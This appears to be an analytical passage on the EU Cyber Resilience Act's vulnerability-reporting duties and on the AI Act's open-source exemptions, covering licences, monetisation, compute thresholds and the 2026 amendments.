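The Linux Foundation (2025) published two reports on the Act in March 2025, including a readiness survey called *Unaware and Uncertain*. ITdaily later reported that 62% of the manufacturers surveyed had never heard of the Act.

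OpenSSF's next survey covered manufacturers and developers around the world. CyberMaterial's *Open Source Community Unprepared* reported in June 2026 that 66% of respondents were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act. The figure was 72% in the United States and Canada, and 41% of organisations had not worked out whether the Act applied to them.

These figures do not show that awareness fell, because never having heard of a law is a much stricter measure than being slightly familiar with it. ITdaily may also have simplified the first result. If the 62% included people who knew a little, awareness barely changed in a year. The Linux Foundation's *Taking Stock of the State of European Cyber Resilience Act CRA Compliance* supports that reading, as it describes the same gaps in both years.

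The 41% is the more worrying number for manufacturers, who need to know whether the Act covers them before they can prepare. Low awareness often does no harm to individual developers, because many have no duties under the Act. The foundation has an interest in stressing the problem because it runs training on the law, though its 90-minute introductory course is free.

### Reporting since September 2026

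The first major duties for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. A company that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

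The reports go through a single online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA. Article 16 partly addresses Robb's objection to disclosing unfixed flaws. It lets the national team delay, for security reasons, passing a report to other countries, and it restricts information about such flaws to those who need it. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Stewards have until 11 December 2027 to start reporting, according to OpenSSF's September guide. This reading is the better one because Article 14 is addressed to manufacturers, and stewards come under parts of it only through Article 24, which has no early starting date. Recital 126 leaves a little room for doubt, since it brings forward "the reporting obligations" without specifying who owes them. In the meantime, anyone may report a flaw voluntarily under Article 15, though the reporting platform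 opened without a function for voluntary reports.

In October 2026 OpenSSF held a workshop on these rules at the Open Source Summit in Prague. OpenSSF (2026) reports that participants were still unsure how to recognise a reportable flaw and how a steward's responsibilities differ from a manufacturer's. They also asked what a company should do when its product contains a component with only one maintainer, or an old version of a well-maintained component. Nobody had an easy answer for abandoned projects, where the manufacturer must fix a flaw but has no one upstream to accept the patch.

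Some manufacturers still hold back fixes because, for commercial reasons, they do not want to reveal which components they use. Kroah-Hartman and Colannino had predicted that companies would keep code private, but because they feared liability. Once Article 13 of the Act applies, a manufacturer that has fixed a flaw in someone else's component will have to share the code or documentation with the component's maintainer.

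### The 2023 predictions so far

The final Act removed the legal basis for the most alarming predictions. Columbro had feared lawsuits against individual contributors, and the unsigned post of September 2023 expected much of the world's open-source software to be blocked in Europe. The Act excludes software that nobody monetises and contributors to other people's projects, so most projects have no legal reason to block European users. The warnings may still have been right about the draft, which lawmakers changed after hearing them.

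Boehm's fear that manufacturers would push work onto upstream developers has proved more accurate. Stenberg has complained about this, and the pressure may grow as more companies begin their due diligence. In its brief guide, OpenSSF expects manufacturers to ask projects for documentation, patches and software bills of materials.

It is too early to judge the prediction that only very large technology companies could comply. Robinson said in Amsterdam that large companies had met most of the requirements for years, while small firms and startups had an "incredible amount of work" ahead. Much depends on the technical standards, which European standards bodies were still writing when Columbro spoke in December 2025. Without them, makers of proprietary products in the lower class of "important" products will need an outside assessment or a suitable certificate. Member states are supposed to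 try to have enough assessment bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before the Act applies in full.

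## The open-source exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act raised the same question as the Cyber Resilience Act: how much the EU should require of people who give their work away. The question is harder for AI because developers can release more than source code. An AI system such as a chatbot consists of a model and the software that runs it. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model on data. If they publish the weights but keep the data and training code private, the result is called an open-weight model.

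Most duties in the AI Act fall on the "provider" of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. The Act defines a provider much as the Cyber Resilience Act defines a manufacturer. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The duties for systems depend on their risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers of chatbots and image generators have lighter disclosure duties.

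### From the 2021 draft to the final text

The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not mention open source. There was little need to, because the draft regulated systems, and a model published on its own stayed outside the law until someone built it into a regulated system. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 position paper by six organisations, approved of that scope. By then the Council had extended the draft to "general purpose AI systems", including open-source ones, and applied many of the high-risk requirements to them.

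Parliament first proposed a broad exemption for open-source "AI components", meaning software, data and models. Its draft of 23 March 2023, reproduced in Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, excluded components that a provider supplied as part of a high-risk or banned system, or one with disclosure duties. The draft took its signs of commercial activity almost word for word from Recital 10 of the draft Cyber Resilience Act. A final sentence also excluded general-purpose models from the exemption.

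In April, eight organisations wrote to four members of Parliament asking them to strike that sentence. The signatories were GitHub, Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), EleutherAI (a nonprofit that trains open language models), LAION (a German nonprofit that publishes training datasets), Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe and Open Future. They accepted rules for commercial and high-risk systems. They wrote that the draft would require nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database for one EleutherAI research project, which had released 16 models, each at 154 stages of training. That total assumes that authorities would count every stage as a separate model, which seems unlikely. Their better argument was that EleutherAI released the models for scientists to study and did not deploy them.

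The sentence survived in substance. The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 exempted open-source components but not "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models. Providers of these models would have to set up a quality management system, log energy use and keep documentation for ten years. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future responded with the July paper. They wrote that volunteers have no compliance staff and usually do not control the computers on which they train models. EleutherAI itself had worked for nearly three years without being a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have kept the documentation.

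The six made five requests:

- Define "AI components".
- Confirm that developing components together and publishing them in a repository creates no duties.
- Have the planned AI Office work with open-source developers.
- Allow limited testing of research systems in real conditions.
- Set basic duties for all foundation models, and heavier ones only for models that are commercially deployed or exceed a threshold.

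The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also has two tiers of duties for models, separated by a threshold. This resembles the paper's fifth request, but doesn't prove that the paper caused it. The six were willing to accept technical documentation as a basic duty for every foundation model, while the final Act waives it for most open-source ones.

No Linux Foundation body signed either document. The foundation had a stake in the outcome, since the July paper lists PyTorch among the software AI developers rely on, but it put its public effort that year into #FixTheCRA. OpenForum Europe, by contrast, signed open letters on both laws that April. The foundation may have lobbied on the AI Act in private, but there is no evidence that it was responsible for the exemptions.

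### What the exemptions lift

Four provisions of the final Act favour open source.

| Provision | Who benefits | What they need not do | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | Providers of open-source AI systems | Comply with the Act for that system | The rules for high-risk systems, banned practices and disclosure |
| Article 25(4) | Publishers of open-source tools and components, except general-purpose models | Make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses their work | No duty to assist that provider |
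| Article 53(2) | Providers of open-source general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation for authorities or prepare it for companies building on the model | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Article 54(6) | Providers of such models based outside the EU | Appoint a representative in the EU | The same two duties |

Article 2(12) sounds like the broadest exemption but has the least effect. An open-source spam filter is outside the Act, but an open-source chatbot must still tell people they are talking to a machine, and an open-source tool for judges may still be covered as high-risk. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a Linux Foundation Europe guide, describes the exemption as "not relevant" to minimal-risk systems because they have no obligations anyway. This is nearly right, but Article 4 requires providers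 of all AI systems to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and Article 2(12) lifts at least that duty.

Article 25(4) addresses a question also raised by the Cyber Resilience Act: whether upstream developers have duties to the companies that build on their software. If a company builds PyTorch into a high-risk system, PyTorch's developers do not have to sign an agreement with the company or help it comply. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page adds only that developers should be encouraged to publish model cards and data sheets, which briefly describe how a model or dataset was made and what it is for.

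The exemption for models has more conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider does not have to publish the training data, so an open-weight model can qualify. Two duties remain because, according to the Commission's *Recital 104* page, open weights reveal little about what a developer trained on or whether the developer respected copyright. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honouring owners' refusals to let others mine their works, and must summarise the training content using the AI Office's template.

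### Licences and money

Recital 102 allows licences to require credit to the original provider or redistribution on the same terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude a model from the exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement for commercial uses or for more than a certain number of users.

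The guidelines are less clear about restrictions on harmful uses. One passage allows no limits on use beyond requiring credit and sharing on the same terms, but another allows proportionate, non-discriminatory limits where a use would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. BigScience, a research collaboration of more than 1,200 people, released its BLOOM language model under a "Responsible AI License", which forbids certain uses. Whether such a licence qualifies probably depends on each use it forbids.

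According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, providers also lose the exemption if they sell a component or otherwise monetise it, for instance through technical support, a software platform or the use of personal data. Transactions between microenterprises are an exception, and hosting a model on an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

Read literally, the recital would deny the exemption to any developer who charges for support. That is stricter than the Cyber Resilience Act, under which support priced at cost need not be commercial. The guidelines are more lenient, treating support as monetisation if users have to buy it to get access to the model or if the model would not work without it. They also treat a model as monetised if it is available only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site. This implies that a developer can offer a free download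 and sell optional hosting without losing the exemption. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Two models, one above the threshold

None of the exemptions for model providers applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training a language model is

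operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, or 63% of the threshold. The exemptions apply if the developer publishes the model under a suitable licence and does not monetise it. The same model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

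A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, more than three times the threshold. Whatever the licence, its provider has to prepare all the documentation, appoint a representative if based outside the EU, and meet the additional duties in Article 55. These are to test the model, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and misuse.

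According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so it could still designate the 70-billion-parameter model.

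The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^22 operations, so its provider would normally have none of these duties. Many hobby and student projects therefore don't need a copyright policy or a training summary.

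### The foundation's guide and its licence

Cailean Osborne's guide appeared on 3 April 2025, four months before the duties for model providers began. Osborne warned developers that the exemptions were "not blank cheques" and called for research into how many developers knew about the Act, practical guidance on duties and licences, and investment in open tools for testing models and marking their output. Unlike the foundation's 2023 guide to the draft Cyber Resilience Act, this one explains an adopted law and does not campaign against it.

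It is also more accurate, with some lapses. Osborne puts the maximum fine for a banned system at €35 million "or global annual turnover", omitting that the limit is 7% of turnover. He also presents outside conformity assessments as a general requirement for high-risk systems, although the Act lets providers of many such systems do their own assessments.

Osborne recommends two projects of the GenAI Commons, a community within the Linux Foundation's AI work. The Model Openness Framework, published in 2024, recommends permissive licences for a model's code, data and documentation. This goes further than Article 53(2), which does not require providers to release training data or code. OpenMDW, a draft licence from March 2025, covers weights, datasets, software and documentation in one text. Developers often apply software licences to weights, although these licences were written for code, so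 a licence designed for models could remove one source of doubt. Others would remain, because a provider who monetises the model or crosses the threshold loses the exemption under any licence.

Osborne also reports a small success in the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that providers can use to show compliance. After input from open-source advocates, whom he does not name, the third draft no longer required an "acceptable use policy". The change mattered because a provider who must restrict how people use a model may be unable to offer it under an open licence.

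The guide does not quote Zemlin, and its reading of the Act is Osborne's.

### Too narrow or too generous

Lawyers and consultants have mostly criticised the exemptions as too narrow. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exemption for AI systems "surprisingly limited". The French consultancy inno3, in *Open Source and AI*, says the Act's wording reflects a narrow idea of open source. Elsewhere it calls the exclusion of open-source systems "largely formal", because the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary remain. This is true for a developer who trains and publishes a general-purpose model, but it matters much less to one who builds a system on somebody else's model, since those two duties fall on the model's provider.

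Informal groups have a stronger complaint, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's steward, a role with its own lighter set of duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium. A volunteer who coordinates a project could therefore be personally responsible for the copyright policy and training summary, and risk a fine.

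The case for tighter rules starts with developers' loss of control over a model once they publish its weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, block users or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot do this to copies on other people's machines. Users can also retrain those copies to remove safeguards. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, one fifteen-thousandth of the original training compute. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of that compute, so someone who did this retraining would take on no duties as a model provider.

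This is a strong reason to test powerful models before release, but a weaker reason to abolish the exemptions. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the exemptions waive only the duties to provide certain documents and appoint a representative, and providers of closed models of the same size don't have to assess systemic risks either. Without the exemptions, authorities would know more about an open model but still couldn't recall it. Lowering the threshold, or having the Commission designate more models as posing systemic risk, would do more because more models would have to be tested before release. Some of the duties would still suit open-weight models poorly. For example, protecting a model against theft is of little use once anyone may download it.

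The open-source coalition answered that openness itself improves safety because outsiders can find faults. Its July paper cites Lensa, an app that produced sexualised pictures of women. A reporter was able to trace the problem to particular training images because LAION had published the dataset. The example is persuasive, but it supports open data more than open weights, and the Act grants the exemption without requiring open data.

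### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The Code of Practice came out shortly before the guidelines of 18 July 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). That was more than two months after the date Osborne had expected. Meta declined to sign the Code, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers may legally refuse to sign, but they must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

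The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said Brussels was now the world's top AI regulator. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so many older open models are still in their grace period.

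By then the EU had also amended the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" package, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs across several digital laws. Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council approved it later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the amendments took effect on 27 July.

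The Digital Omnibus on AI left most of the open-source provisions unchanged. Article 2(12) is the same as before in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Articles 53(2) or 54(6). It does reword Article 25(4) to include AI models among the things a supplier may provide, but the open-source exemption in that paragraph still mentions only tools, services, processes and components "other than general-purpose AI models". A small open model that recognises tumours, for example, is probably still exempt, because Recital 103 counts models as components. The exemption matters more now because breaching Article 25(4) can lead to a fine.

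Duties for developers of high-risk systems, open-source or not, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks that the EU has only given itself more time, a view that is about right for the open-source exemptions.

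The exception is a new ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Article 2(12) does not protect open-source systems from it. A provider breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce such material, or if it foreseeably does so without "significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards.

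The recitals say that measures to correct misuse should be reasonable given how a system reaches its users, and mention open-source releases. A developer who publishes an image generator can clean the training data and train the model to refuse, but anyone can delete a filter from published code. The amendments do not define whether deleting a few lines is a significant modification. If it is not, a filter alone will rarely be enough for an open release, and developers will have to build the safeguards into the model.
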